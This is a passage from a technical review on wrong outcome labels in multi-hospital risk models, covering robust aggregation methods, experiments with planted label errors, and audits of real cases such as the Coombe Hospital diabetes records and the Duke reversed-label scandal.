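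The number of checked records needed depends on the size of the error. In the ten-hospital example, a hospital's discrepancy is the difference between its recorded death rate and the true one. With 20 randomly chosen reference records, the discrepancy for the hospital with reversed labels is six standard errors. For a hospital that misses two thirds of its deaths, the discrepancy is more than three standard errors with 100 records. But a false-alarm rate of 2% changes the death rate by only 1.6 percentage points, and detecting that at two standard errors would take about 2,900 checked records, even if the hospital were very large.

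The reference set must also resemble the population the model will serve. In the activity test with flipped labels, FLTrust's error rose from 4% to 7% when 80% of the reference records showed the same activity, and to 48% when all of them did. On digits spread evenly across the sources, the error rose from 4% to 78% when 80% of the reference images showed the same digit.

A reference set from one hospital penalises hospitals that differ from that one, even if their labels are correct. With a reference set from a general hospital, a specialist hospital with perfect labels has a discrepancy of 0.13, close to the 0.14 of a general hospital that misses two thirds of its deaths. At λ = 4.4, neither hospital receives any weight. The specialist hospitals' high-risk patients then get a predicted risk of 39% instead of 12.5%, the same as with the median.

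Even with a reference set drawn evenly from all ten hospitals, the specialist hospitals still receive practically no weight at this value of λ, because they are further from the average than the general hospitals. Equal weights would reproduce the mixture exactly, but the bound adds up the discrepancies of single sources without accounting for how they cancel out. A larger λ would restore weight to the specialist hospitals, but also some of the influence of any corrupted source.

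Reviewers can avoid this by checking each hospital's labels against its own charts. At the hospital with a 2% false-alarm rate, a review of 100 recorded deaths would find about six patients who had survived. At the hospital that misses two thirds of its deaths, a review of 100 recorded survivors would find about 16 who had died. A specialist hospital with accurate labels would pass both reviews, however unusual its patients are.

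## Experiments that plant errors at some sources

Researchers can measure how much label errors harm a model by taking labels they trust, changing some of them and training the same model on both versions. A chart review can show that a hospital's labels are wrong, but it cannot measure this harm. The most useful experiment for a hospital consortium would train a risk model on several sources, with the outcome labels corrupted at exactly one. It would compare averaging with the robust methods, with and without the errors, and check predicted risks against observed frequencies. None of the experiments in this section does all of this. Most use images, and those closest to medicine either leave the labels unchanged or train on a single source.

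Most also report accuracy or AUC instead of calibration, and these measures can miss the damage completely. In the ten-hospital example, reversing a tenth of the labels raises the predicted risk of low-risk patients from 5% to 14%. At a 50% cut-off, the pooled model and a model trained on correct labels both predict survival for everyone, so both are right for 77.5% of patients. Both also have an AUC of 0.75.

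### A median in one-round logistic regression

Tong, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Robust-ODAL*, adapted an existing method, ODAL, that fits a logistic regression across hospitals with a single exchange of information. It works in four steps:

1. A lead site fits a logistic regression to its own records and sends the coefficients to the other sites.
2. Each site calculates the gradient of its average log-likelihood (minus the log loss) at those coefficients and sends it back.
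3. The lead site takes the median of each gradient entry across all sites, including itself. The original ODAL takes the average, weighted by number of records.
4. The lead site finds the coefficients β that maximise its own log-likelihood plus (median gradient − own gradient) × β.

Suppose an accurate hospital leads in the ten-hospital example. The other accurate hospitals return gradients near zero, and the reversed hospital returns 0.55 for the intercept and 0.10 for the high-risk coefficient. ODAL averages the ten gradients to 0.055 and 0.010, which moves the predicted risks to 14% and 42%, the same as pooling. Taking the median instead gives a gradient close to zero, so the predictions stay near 5% and 40%.

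Tong and colleagues assume that the lead site belongs to the majority, but in this example even the hospital with reversed labels could lead. Its first model predicts risks of 95% and 60%. The nine other hospitals return nearly identical gradients, and the median of these brings the predictions back to about 5% and 40%. This works because step 4 subtracts the lead site's own gradient, which cancels the effect of its labels on everything except the starting coefficients. The correction is exact only if the lead site has the same mix of patients as the others.

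The simulations used 10 or 50 sites with 750 to 1,250 patients each. The model had two inputs, a continuous one similar to body mass index and a yes-or-no exposure such as taking a drug. At 10% or 20% of the sites, the average of the continuous input was about two standard deviations higher than at the other sites, and 70% of patients had the exposure, compared with 25% to 35% elsewhere. Such differences exist in practice. Tong and colleagues cite a Crohn's disease drug given to 23% of young patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia and 80% at one in Boston.

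In one set of simulations, only the inputs differed between sites. In the other, the outlying sites also had a different outcome rate and different coefficients. No labels were wrong in either set, so the evidence about label errors is indirect.

The results covered 100 repetitions of each setting, for outcomes with a prevalence of 37% and 0.8%:

| Outcome | Only inputs differ | Outcome rate and coefficients differ too |
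|---|---|---|
| Common (37%) | All methods similar | Median less biased than ODAL, similar to meta-analysis |
| Rare (0.8%) | Median better than ODAL and meta-analysis | Median much better than ODAL, also better than meta-analysis |

Meta-analysis here means a weighted average of the coefficients fitted at each site. It probably did worse for the rare outcome because an average-sized site had only about eight events, too few for a stable fit. Gradients don't have this problem because they stay finite even at a site with no events.

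These results cover only the log-odds ratio for the exposure, so they do not show whether the predicted risks were accurate. Every simulation also included outlying sites, so none measured how much accuracy is lost by using the median when all sites are similar. Tong and colleagues recommend the original ODAL when sites are similar and warn that the median is less precise when there are few sites.

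They then used five insurance databases to study risk factors for heart attack among people taking medicine for depression.

| Database | Patients | Heart attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese insurance | 1,976 | 2 | 0.10% |
| US commercial insurance (lead site) | 64,222 | 155 | 0.24% |
| Optum (US) | 62,348 | 360 | 0.58% |
| US Medicaid | 59,861 | 438 | 0.73% |
| US Medicare | 69,164 | 1,207 | 1.75% |

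For most risk factors, ODAL's estimates were closer to those from pooling all the records, and the median gave the widest confidence intervals. Tong and colleagues argue that the pooled estimates may be biased because the Japanese patients and the older Medicare patients differ from the rest. The true coefficients are unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which method was more accurate. The wide intervals may simply reflect the imprecision of a median of five.

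The table also shows that the unweighted median can harm calibration by making a model underpredict risk. A model with no inputs would predict a risk of 0.58%, the median of the five databases' rates. That would mean about 1,490 heart attacks across the databases, but 2,162 occurred. The Japanese database, with two heart attacks, counts as much as Medicare, with 1,207. Without the Japanese database, the median would be 0.65%.

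### Missed cases at the only training hospital

In *Addressing label noise for electronic health records* (2024), Yang, Triendl and colleagues planted errors in real patients' labels. Their models used blood tests and vital signs to predict whether people arriving at an emergency department had COVID-19. The researchers trained the models on 22,737 visits to Portsmouth hospitals, of which 1,182 were positive, and tested them on other Portsmouth patients and on patients at three other English hospital trusts.

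They changed between 10% and 40% of the positive training labels to negative, and 0.5% of the negative ones to positive. This imitates the errors of the PCR test, which missed an estimated 10% to 20% of infections but gave few false positives. The basic model was a neural network trained with log loss.

The remedy they studied most closely, neighbour consistency, adds a penalty when the prediction for a patient differs from the predictions for the ten most similar patients. A single false label then has less effect, because the neighbours' predictions counteract it. The penalty begins after the network has trained for about 30 passes through the data. The table gives the AUC, and the last two columns are averages over four sets of patients from the other trusts.

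| Positives recorded as negative | Portsmouth, log loss | Portsmouth, with neighbour penalty | Elsewhere, log loss | Elsewhere, with neighbour penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None planted | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| 10% | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.870 | 0.872 |
| 20% | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.873 |
| 30% | 0.856 | 0.886 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| 40% | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.870 |

The penalty prevented most of the drop in performance, and it did no measurable harm when no errors were planted. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have helped slightly even then because the original labels already contained errors. Many of the test labels could have the same kinds of errors. The test set from Oxford's first wave is an exception because its uninfected patients had all visited before the pandemic. When 40% of positives were mislabelled, the AUC in that set fell from 0.843 to 0.805 with log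 loss, but only from 0.845 to 0.842 with the penalty.

Mix-up, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of patients and their labels, worked about as well. Label smoothing, which replaces the labels 0 and 1 with less extreme values, worked least well of the three. Yang and colleagues did not test a robust loss. They point out that such losses can discard informative patients, because outliers in medical data are often real.

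The small changes in AUC correspond to a larger change in false alarms. With the cut-off set to detect about 85% of infections, the basic model trained without planted errors gave false alarms for 278 of every 1,000 uninfected patients in Portsmouth. That number rose to 452 when 40% of positives were mislabelled.

Calibration would also get worse, although the experiment did not measure it. At the highest error rate, the training data contain about 817 recorded positives instead of 1,182. A model that matches these labels predicts 31% too few infections. The neighbour penalty can't correct this, because similar patients have the same share of missing cases.

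All the training data came from the corrupted source, which makes this a harsher test than most consortia would face. If Portsmouth were one of ten equally large trusts and the other nine had correct labels, a 40% miss rate there would amount to 4% across the pool. That is below the mildest setting in the experiment, where the AUC hardly changed. The result does not extend to a reversed column, which contributes far more errors.

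Unchecked test labels are a separate problem. Filippozzi, Mazuelas and Urteaga (2024), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers for Mislabeled Data*, address both training and testing with wrong patient outcomes. A minimax risk classifier is trained to minimize its worst-case loss over all probability distributions consistent with the data. The calculation also gives an upper limit on the expected loss. They adapt this limit to noisy labels and use it to estimate performance when no clean test data exist, and they report that this avoids overly optimistic estimates. A hospital could use such a limit to judge a model without relying entirely on its own labels, but it would still need a realistic assumption about the label errors.

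### One aircraft operator in four

Mitra and colleagues simulated four airlines that jointly predict engine failures, and corrupted the labels at one of them. Each airline had records of 50 engines run until they failed. Two airlines' engines had one type of fault, and the other two airlines' had two types. A small neural network predicted both the number of flight cycles an engine had left and whether it would fail within 30 cycles. The corrupted airline reversed all its yes-or-no failure labels but left the remaining-life figures correct.

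They repeated the test with six operators, and with four operators on harder data covering six flight conditions. The table shows the typical error in remaining life, in cycles, averaged over five runs.

| Setting | Labels | Average | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators | All correct | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| Four operators | One reversed | 28.7 | 21.7 | 23.8 |
| Four operators, harder data | All correct | 20.3 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
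| Four operators, harder data | One reversed | 28.1 | 22.6 | 31.5 |
| Six operators | All correct | 16.5 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Six operators | One reversed | 18.6 | 17.6 | 19.2 |

The median was better than averaging in every test with reversed labels, and at most 0.6 cycles worse with correct labels. On the easier data with four operators, the median has the lower expected error if reversal affects more than about one consortium in 55. On the harder data, the threshold is about one in ten. These figures are rough, because the differences with correct labels are smaller than the variation between runs.

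When the labels were correct, Krum was the least accurate rule in all three settings. Its error also varied between runs. With four operators and reversed labels, the error was near 19 cycles in four runs and about 41 in the fifth, where Krum had selected a poorly fitting model from an operator with correct labels.

Robust aggregation did not make it worthwhile to join a consortium with a corrupted member. An operator training alone on its own 50 engines had an average error of 17.9 cycles, compared with 21.7 for median aggregation across four operators when one had reversed labels. Reversed labels did much less harm to averaging with six operators, adding 2.1 cycles of error instead of the 12.1 they added with four.

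The table reports errors in predicted remaining life, for which every label was correct. The reversed failure labels affected these predictions only because the network used most of the same parameters for both tasks. The results therefore do not show errors in the predicted probability of failure, which is the closest equivalent of a patient's risk.

### Simulated clinics that send false updates

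Badidi and Elharrouss used small photographs and lines of Shakespeare as stand-ins for medical data in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI*. They divided the data unevenly among 100 simulated sites, ten of which took part in each round. The model was logistic regression extended to several categories. The corrupted sites had correct labels but sent false updates, which is a more severe fault than reversed outcome labels.

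They compared averaging and the median with their own rule, which gives each site a trust score. The score depends mainly on whether the site's update points in the same direction as the median update, but also on how stable its updates are in length and how closely its label frequencies match the overall ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data | Corrupted sites | Average | Median | Trust score |
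|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | None | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Photographs | 10% | 24.5 | 36.3 | 38.6 |
| Photographs | 30% | 5.4 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| Text | None | 27.4 | 24.3 | 27.2 |
| Text | 10% | 18.9 | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| Text | 30% | 8.9 | 21.6 | 20.7 |

The rows without corruption are the most relevant to hospitals because their results do not depend on the type of fault. The median barely lowered accuracy on the photographs but lowered it by 3.1 percentage points on the text, more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. The trust score lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

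Its protection against bad labels is less certain. With 30% of sites corrupted, the average final score on the photographs was 0.64 for honest sites and 0.54 for corrupted ones, a small difference. In a separate test with 20% corrupted, removing the limit on update length reduced accuracy from 36.0% to 29.9%, more than removing any other component. That limit would do little against reversed labels, because they produce updates of ordinary length. Comparing label frequencies could also lower the score of a specialist hospital with few deaths.

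### Errors spread over a hundred sources

The largest comparisons of methods for noisy labels use neural networks and many small sources. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early standard benchmark, with 20 settings, six datasets and nine methods. *FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 18 methods and included human annotators' mistakes and labels taken from shopping websites.

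Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) compared sixteen existing methods with a new one, MaskedOptim, in *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization*. They used 100 sources, ten of which took part in each round. When they planted errors, the share of false labels rose steadily from zero at the first source to 40% or 80% at the last, so nearly every source had some.

The table shows the results with the photographs and news articles divided unevenly and the clothing pictures divided randomly. The figures for the photographs and clothing pictures are percentages classified correctly, averaged over categories for the photographs. The figures for the news articles are F1 scores, which combine the share of items found with the share of alarms that were correct.

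| Data and label errors | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | MaskedOptim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 0–40% random errors | 63.0 | 63.7 | 61.0 | 36.3 | 71.3 |
| Photographs, 0–80% random errors | 45.3 | 48.3 | 42.8 | 28.4 | 61.7 |
| Photographs, human errors (40%) | 73.4 | 71.8 | 65.7 | 36.8 | 81.4 |
| News articles, 0–80% random errors | 58.8 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 57.3 |
| Clothing, website errors (39%) | 69.3 | 69.0 | 68.6 | 67.3 | 71.9 |

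The median was two to three points better than averaging when the planted errors reached 80% at the worst sources. With errors up to 40%, the two were nearly equal on the photographs. With real errors, averaging was slightly better than the median and clearly better than the trimmed mean on the photographs. This is likely because dividing the data among sources gave them all similar rates of real errors, and a median across sources can't filter out a mistake that most of them share.

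Planted errors can also exaggerate the harm. About 40% of the photographs' labels were wrong on average in both the second and third rows, but averaging scored 45.3% with planted errors and 73.4% with human ones. Human annotators tend to confuse similar categories, whereas with random errors a ship can be labelled a frog. The planted errors were also concentrated at some of the sources, so the two rows differ in more than the kind of mistake.

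Differences between sources explain much of Krum's poor performance. When the photographs with human errors were divided at random, Krum scored 72.6% and averaging scored 87.3%. With the uneven division in the table, the gap grew from 15 points to 37. No runs used correct labels, so how much accuracy each rule loses on clean data is unknown.

The paper lists three robust losses, including absolute error and generalised cross-entropy, but reports no results for them, so it does not show how they compare with medians. Konstantinov and Lampert compared the two approaches directly on product reviews, and the robust loss did worse than every median.

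MaskedOptim first trains a shared model by averaging for 30 rounds. Each source then reports the model's average loss for each category, and the server sorts the sources into two groups by these losses. In the noisier group, the method gradually replaces labels that disagree with the model's predictions. MaskedOptim also combines all the updates with a form of geometric median.

For a risk model, each hospital would report its average loss among recorded deaths and among recorded survivors. In the ten-hospital example, where the pooled model predicts 14% and 42%, an accurate hospital would report 0.99 and 0.30 and the reversed one would report 1.54 and 0.50, so the server could easily separate them.

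But it would also separate the three specialist hospitals from the seven general ones in the example, although every label is correct. With a model trained on all ten, the losses are 1.38 and 0.18 at a general hospital and 1.69 and 0.20 at a specialist one. MaskedOptim could then replace accurate records of patients who survived with the model's more pessimistic predictions. On the news articles, MaskedOptim was slightly worse than plain averaging for three of the four error patterns.

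In one test, MaskedOptim's accuracy was 72.4% with the geometric median, 65.4% with the coordinate-wise median and 71.7% with averaging. The better median added only 0.7 percentage points over averaging, so most of MaskedOptim's advantage over older methods came from how it handled labels at the sources, not from robust aggregation.

### Whole sources or scattered errors

Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, used real disagreements between medical experts instead of planted flips. The models outlined structures such as lung nodules and tumours in six sets of images, each divided among three to five sources. For five sets, the noisy labels were outlines by a single expert, and the clean labels combined several experts' outlines. For the sixth, a computer drew the noisy outlines and an expert drew the clean ones.

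They compared averaging with four methods designed for noisy labels. FedSelect chooses records and sources based on how their losses change during training. IOP-FL gives each source its own version of the model. FedCorr tries to correct the labels, and FedA3I adjusts each source's weight according to whether its outlines tend to be too large or too small. The table shows the overlap between predicted and clean outlines, scored from 0 to 100 and averaged over the six datasets.

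| Method | All labels clean | Half noisy at every source | All noisy at some sources | All labels noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| FedSelect | 72.1 | 70.7 | 68.6 | 67.1 |
| IOP-FL | 71.3 | 70.9 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| FedCorr | 66.9 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 64.2 |
| FedA3I | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 63.6 |

FedA3I comes closest to robust aggregation, since it changes the weights of whole sources. It lost 3.6 points with clean labels and never made up the loss, even when some sources had only noisy labels. FedSelect and IOP-FL beat averaging by one or two points at most, including with clean labels, so their advantage may come from better training in general rather than from protection against errors. Bujotzek and colleagues did not test a median or a robust loss.

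Noisy labels did more harm when they filled whole sources than when they were spread evenly. The scores in the table aren't enough to show this, because the share of noisy labels also varied. But in the lung scans, averaging scored 52.6 when two of the four sources had only noisy outlines, even though these were just 29% of the training outlines. When half the outlines in every source were noisy, it scored 56.7, about the same as with clean ones. The mouse tumours and one of the two sets of magnetic resonance images showed the same pattern. This agrees with the theory of Farhadkhani and colleagues for sources that differ strongly, although an outline that is slightly too large is a much milder error than a death recorded as a survival.

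### Errors in the trusted data

Researchers can also plant errors in the reference set to test methods that rely on it. In *Dawid-Skene-model-based label-noise mitigation for federated learning*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put false labels into the server's trusted reference set and trained models with three such methods. One weights the sources, one excludes some of them and one selects which to use. All three became less accurate as the share of false reference labels rose. A consortium therefore has to check its reference records more carefully than ordinary ones.

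The paper's own method, FedDS, needs reference records but no labels for them. Each source's model classifies the records, and the server finds the true answers and error rates that best explain the pattern of agreement among the models. It starts with a guess at the true answers, uses the guess to estimate each model's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A source's weight is proportional to the share of cases its model classifies correctly, averaged over the categories.

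This method would need changes before it could protect a risk model. In the ten-hospital example, the model from each hospital with accurate labels gives every patient a risk of death below 50%, and so predicts that everyone survives. The model from the hospital with reversed labels predicts that everyone dies. The server can detect that one model disagrees, but because the majority classifies no patients as deaths, it can't estimate how well any model identifies deaths. Comparing predicted risks instead of yes-or-no answers would keep information that those answers discard.

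The weights also do little to limit a bad model's influence when there are only two categories. A model that guesses at random is right for half of the deaths and half of the survivors, so Dong and colleagues' formula gives it half the weight of a perfect model. If one of ten hospitals sent such a model and the other nine sent perfect ones, the random model's share of the total weight would fall only from 10% to about 5%.

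## Audits and case reports of real label errors

Experiments with planted errors show what wrong labels can do to a model, but they can't show how often real labels are wrong, because the researchers choose how many to change. Measuring that requires comparing real labels with a better record of what happened. The German sepsis review made this comparison at ten hospitals and found that some hospitals missed far more cases than others. An audit can also show how much a model changes when its developer removes the wrong labels, and a detailed test of this comes from a Dublin hospital.

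### Diabetes records at a Dublin maternity hospital

Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records and Its Impact on Machine Learning*, audited 37,651 pregnancy records at the Coombe Hospital from 2018 to 2022. The outcome was gestational diabetes, which develops during pregnancy. Midwives record it by choosing from a drop-down list. The hospital's diabetes team keeps a separate database, adding each woman once a laboratory glucose tolerance test confirms the diagnosis. The audit used the team's database as the ground truth.

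The team's database listed 3,952 cases, and the hospital record missed 564 of them, a miss rate b of 14.3%. The hospital record listed 4,159 cases, and the team's database did not confirm 771 of them. These were 18.5% of the recorded cases and 2.3% of the women without diabetes, which is the false-alarm rate a. Because far more women were without diabetes than with it, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. Prevalence was 11.0% in the hospital record and 10.5% in the team's database, so a check of the overall rate would have found almost nothing wrong.

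The share of recorded diagnoses that were unconfirmed also changed over time, from 30% in 2020 to 11% in 2021. A consortium that treats each hospital as a single source would mix data from one bad year with data from four better ones.

### Correcting the training labels and the test labels

Germaine and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict the diagnosis from 79 inputs available at the first hospital visit, typically in the twelfth week, leaving out records from 2020. One model was trained on the hospital's labels and another on "validated" labels, from only the records on which the two databases agreed. The table gives the AUC and the average precision, which summarises how many of the women flagged by the model are recorded cases.

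| Training labels | Test labels | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Validated | Hospital | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Cleaning the training labels made no practical difference, and calibration hardly changed. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and higher if the predictions are too close together, was 0.984 with the hospital's labels and 0.955 with the validated ones. Three other types of model gave similar results.

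Germaine and colleagues suggest that the errors had little effect because they made up only 3.5% of the records, but their distribution probably mattered too. The unconfirmed diagnoses seem to have been mostly in women whose inputs already indicated a raised risk, where they did little harm to the model. If false alarms and misses had occurred at random at these rates, the formula for recorded risk implies that every input would have lost about a fifth of its effect for a woman with a 10% risk. The calibration slope would then have been clearly above 1. The formula for AUC on corrupted labels likewise gives about 0.76 for the last row of the table, not 0.814. Clerical errors that occur at random could do more damage at the same error rates.

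The validated data leave out every woman whose diagnosis was in dispute instead of including her with a corrected label, so the first two rows do not show how well either model predicts for those women.

The wrong test labels had a larger effect, but only on average precision. Suppose the model flags 100 women, of whom 45 have diabetes. If the hospital record misses one case in seven, about six of the 45 look like false alarms. Precision then drops from 45% to about 39%, which is close to the fall in the table. The AUC barely changes because it compares cases with all the recorded non-cases, and the missed cases are less than 2% of those.

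### Why AUC fell while average precision rose

To test higher error rates, Germaine and colleagues changed up to 90% of the validated cases to non-cases and up to 90% of the validated non-cases to cases. When they did this to the training labels, performance on clean test labels declined gradually, and false cases lowered it more than missed cases did. When they did it to the test labels, false cases steadily lowered the AUC, but average precision fell and then rose.

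The formula for AUC on corrupted labels reproduces the first pattern. The table applies it to a model with a true AUC of 0.817 at a prevalence of 11.7%, as in the validated data. The last column gives the average precision of a model that ranks women at random, which equals the share of women recorded as cases.

| Change to the test labels | Recorded cases per 100 women | AUC of the model | Average precision of random ranking |
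|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 10% of cases become non-cases | 11 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| 10% of non-cases become cases | 21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 50% of non-cases become cases | 56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 90% of non-cases become cases | 91 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Labelling non-cases as cases does more harm here than missing true cases, because the outcome is fairly rare. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 regardless of the number of cases, so the model's AUC falls towards 0.5 as the labels become closer to random.

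Average precision has no such fixed floor. It falls at first, because most of the false cases have low predicted risks and the model finds them only by flagging many women. It rises once most women are recorded as cases, because nearly anyone the model flags then counts as correct. A developer who relied on average precision alone could see a higher score on a badly corrupted test set and conclude that the model had improved.

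These changes were random, and Germaine and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real health records may not follow that pattern.

### Reversed labels at Duke University

The best-documented case of reversed labels comes from cancer research. In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University published models to predict whether a tumour would respond to a particular drug. They took laboratory cell lines known to be sensitive or resistant to the drug, found genes whose activity differed between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes. They then tested the models on patient data.

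Statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center tried to reproduce the work for colleagues who wanted to use it, and reported their findings in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009). Their first clue was in the patient counts for the drug doxorubicin. The Duke paper reported 23 sensitive patients and 99 resistant ones, but the study that had supplied the data listed 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Both totals were 122, and the proportions were nearly reversed. The Duke researchers replied that their labels were accurate.

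Baggerly and Coombes then examined the data file that Duke had posted, which had measurements and labels for its cell lines but no names. They matched all 8,958 rows exactly to a public table of measurements from the same cell lines, and so identified every cell line in the training data. The training labels were reversed. For example, NCI/ADR-RES was labelled sensitive, although its name marks it as resistant to adriamycin, another name for doxorubicin.

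Only 84 of the 122 patient samples in the test data were distinct, and some appeared more than once with different labels. One sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant. Duke replaced the file with a list of 95 samples, 80 of them distinct. The original study classed 48 of these 80 as sensitive, but Duke's new list labeled 29 of the 48 as resistant and gave another six both labels.

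The labels for the lung cancer drug pemetrexed were reversed, as they were for doxorubicin. For every drug with more than one published source, the sources disagreed at least once about which group was sensitive. Baggerly and Coombes blame simple habits, such as coding the groups as 0 and 1 instead of naming them, or keeping labels in a separate table with nothing to link them to the measurements. Any hospital that exports an outcome column can make the same mistakes.

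A reversal is hard to notice if it affects the training and test labels alike, because the model appears accurate even though it recommends the drug to the patients least likely to benefit. This could have harmed patients, since Duke was already using the models to choose chemotherapy in three clinical trials. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), the official inquiry, the trials had enrolled 127 patients by July 2010.

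Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly reported to the university that all the samples in a newly posted validation set had wrong labels. University leaders did not tell the reviewers because they were concerned that it might bias them. The reviewers judged the approach viable, although they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the results, and the trials resumed in early 2010. Duke suspended them again that July and ended all three by February 2011. Journals retracted the main papers, but none of Potti's 162 co-authors had asked for a retraction before Duke contacted them.

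The inquiry also describes label errors that could be found only by comparing individual patients with the original data. In a set of 133 breast cancer patients, Duke's version and the original both had 34 responders and 99 non-responders, but Duke's version had the wrong label for 24 patients. It listed 12 responders as non-responders and 12 non-responders as responders, so b was 35% and a was 12%. The test for doxorubicin seemed to work with these labels, but there was no evidence that it did once they were corrected.

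The US Office of Research Integrity's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) states that Potti deliberately introduced some of these errors by altering datasets to make the predictions look more accurate. The listed alterations include the reversed labels of the 24 patients and, in another dataset, switched cancer recurrence records for 46 of 89 samples. Potti settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The list does not include the reversed cell-line labels for doxorubicin and pemetrexed, which could have been honest mistakes.

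When Baggerly and Coombes repeated the procedure with the label errors corrected, its predictions were no better than chance. In Dublin, the inputs did predict the outcome, and the wrong labels obscured very little of that relationship.

### Swapped samples in gene-expression data

Laboratory staff can also attach one patient's measurements to another patient's details. Some genes are active only in men or only in women, so researchers can look for such mix-ups by comparing a sample's gene activity with the recorded sex. In *Whose sample is it anyway?*, Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016) checked 4,160 samples from 70 public datasets and found mismatches in 83 samples (2%), spread across 32 datasets (46%).

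Other checks have given similar results. Lohr, Hellwig and colleagues (2015, *Identification of sample annotation errors in gene expression datasets*) also looked for patients whose data duplicated another patient's. They found errors in 40% of 45 datasets, according to Grinberg's summary (2015, *Highlight report*). Using a much larger collection, Flynn, Chang and Altman (2021, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*) estimate that 3% of human samples in mixed-sex studies have the wrong sex label, and that 52% of these studies contain at least one such sample.

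The true rate of mix-ups is probably higher, since this check cannot detect a swap between two people of the same sex. Grinberg notes that about half of all swaps go unnoticed when a dataset has equal numbers of men and women. In such a dataset, a mismatch rate of 2% would mean that about 4% of samples belong to someone else.

Such a rate would do little harm to most risk models. If 4% of patients receive the label of a randomly chosen other patient and 10% of all patients have the outcome, 3.6% of the true cases become non-cases and 0.4% of the non-cases become cases. However, swaps don't change the total number of cases, so comparing case rates between sources cannot reveal them.

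It is harder to tell from these totals whether mix-ups cluster by source. If the 70 datasets were equally large and the 83 mismatches had fallen at random, about 70% of the datasets would have had at least one, but only 46% did. This gap is weak evidence of clustering, because the datasets differ in size and a single swap between a man and a woman creates two mismatches. Better evidence comes from four laboratories that analysed brain tissue from the same group of donors. Toker and colleagues found one mismatch at one laboratory, five at another and none at the other two. The mismatches at the two laboratories involved different donors, whose samples were correctly labelled elsewhere. The donors' records were therefore right, and the mix-ups probably happened at the two laboratories or on the way to them.

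### One outcome, several definitions

Outcome definitions vary even among models of the same disease. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found that three studies used the current clinical definition, one used an older definition and one used a bedside warning score as a substitute. Another used diagnosis codes to develop its model and the clinical definition to test it. In that study, a change in performance between development and testing could come from differences in the patients, the labels or both.

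The same difficulty arises in networks that run one analysis on many databases. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* tested a publicly advertised risk score on health records from several sources and warns that it is difficult to develop definitions that are valid for every dataset. The network used the original developers' definitions of the inputs. The paper suggests that these may not have suited all the databases, which could explain part of the score's drop in performance.

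Reps (2025) directly tested how much such choices matter in nine prediction tasks across seven databases, using three or four definitions of each outcome and three ways of choosing the patients. Varying one choice at a time separates the effect of the definition from that of the database, which is impossible when comparing two hospitals with different coding rules. In the Dutch cardiovascular study by van Os and colleagues, a narrower definition mainly harmed calibration, so comparing only AUCs across a network would have shown little of the harm.

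Definitions also change over time. Putnam, Gout and colleagues (2025), in *CanID*, combined childhood cancer samples from several research programmes. They reviewed every case again because the samples spanned ten years, during which diagnostic criteria may have changed. For seven samples, a recent paper had replaced the correct leukaemia type, given in the original publication, with a wrong one. The samples' gene activity supported the original label.

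A consortium can look for such differences before it trains a model. *CohortDiagnostics* (Rao, Shoaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that evaluates a definition across a network by comparing the characteristics of the patients it selects in each database. The comparison needs only summary figures, so it suits hospitals that cannot share records. It can show that a definition selects unusual patients at one hospital, but someone must still investigate whether the patients or the coding caused the difference.

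### Errors that an audit can miss

An audit that checks only recorded cases cannot find missed ones. At the Coombe Hospital, such an audit would have found the 771 unconfirmed diagnoses but none of the 564 missed cases, because those were among the 33,492 women recorded as not having diabetes. Without the diabetes team's database, a reviewer would have had to read about 60 of these women's charts, on average, to find each missed case.

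The diabetes team's database, used as the reference, may also be wrong. During the pandemic in 2020, the Coombe replaced the two-hour glucose test with shorter tests. The database relied on the longer test, so some of that year's unconfirmed diagnoses may have been real. The prevalence in the database also fell to 7.7%, from 11.2% in the other years. The true prevalence had probably not fallen, so some cases were likely missing from both databases. An audit that compares the two would count them as confirmed non-cases.

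Even a perfect reference gives uncertain error rates if the audit is small, as most are. Goldstein and colleagues describe a way to carry this uncertainty into the results:

1. In the audited records, estimate how likely the outcome is for patients with and without the recorded label.
2. Draw a plausible pair of these probabilities, allowing for the size of the audit.
3. Use them to simulate a true label for every patient whose record nobody checked.
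4. Repeat the analysis with the simulated labels, and then repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The spread of the results shows how much the conclusions depend on the unknown errors. The method requires the audited patients to resemble the others, so a hospital can't safely use another hospital's error rates. If one of the worst-coding hospitals in Germany had used the rate from one of the best, it would have failed to account for most of its missed sepsis cases.

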